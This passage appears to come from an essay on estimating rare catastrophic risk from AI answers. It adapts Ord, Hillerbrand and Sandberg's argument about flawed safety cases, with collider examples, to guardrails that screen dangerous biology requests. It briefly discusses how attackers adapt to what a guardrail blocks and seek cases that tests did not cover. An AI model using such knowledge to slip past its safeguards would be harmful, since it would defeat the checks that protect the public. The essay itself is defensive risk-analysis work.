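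These results concern only what a model does. For a system's answer to cause an outbreak, the model must produce it and someone must then use it successfully:

P(harm) = P(dangerous answer) × P(harm, given that answer)

The new methods can help with the first factor. The second depends on how many would-be attackers there are and how hard it is to make and spread a pathogen, and sampling model outputs cannot reveal either.

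A guardrail's decisions are also outputs, though, so a developer could collect requests that experts agree are dangerous, score how close the guardrail comes to releasing an answer to each, and extrapolate to its rarest mistakes. The main obstacle would be that attackers change their methods once they learn what a guardrail blocks, whereas Jones and colleagues' method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum's training can work without that assumption, but it uses only inputs in the training set, which would not include a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

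### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even a careful estimate may rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the supposition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

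Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its apparently solid argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, the risk is one in 10,000. Multiplying these two probabilities shows that the possible flaw contributes one in ten million to the overall risk, a hundred times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. In Ord and colleagues' example, both of these probabilities are one in 1,000, and the result is about one in a million.

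The adjustment matters mainly for very small estimates. Adding one in ten million to the panel's 0.3% makes no practical difference.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. In hospitals, where arithmetic mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of doses are wrong. A 1999 analysis put the chance that a particle collider in New York State would produce matter that could destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

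Physicists later found a gap in the collider's safety case. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that nobody would have been left to observe the Earth's destruction. The corrected analysis was even more reassuring, with an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion a year, but by then the collider had already run for five years on the basis of the flawed analysis.

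The chance of catastrophe if a safety argument is flawed is harder to estimate than the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculated how low the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptably safe. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, that figure would have to be below 0.15%, given the 6.5 billion lives at stake. They knew of no argument for a number that low.

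Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They see no reason to think dropping the pencil is riskier than holding on to it, so the two possibilities cancel out. The same applies to a guardrail. Suppose the predictor puts the risk at one in a billion whether or not the system answers. If a possible flaw adds one in ten million to both figures, their ratio stays the same. If the flaw is in the reason for thinking this particular answer harmless, it adds one in ten million only to the risk of releasing the answer. The log-odds then rise by 4.6, and the guardrail would probably refuse. Adding this allowance to every answer would make the system useless, so developers would have to reserve it for subjects where they have reason to doubt the predictor.

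A second argument can reduce the allowance if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the risk of harm is one in 10,000 when both fail, the allowance is only one in ten billion, a tenth of the original estimate. A safety report on the Large Hadron Collider used three such arguments. The first was that tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. The third was that stable, neutral black holes either would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

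If a harm predictor gives a number without an argument that anyone can inspect, its developers would have to estimate its failure rate from tests with known answers. If it made no serious underestimates in 3,000 independent cases, the rule of three would support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. That figure would hold only for cases like those tested, and an attacker would look for different ones.
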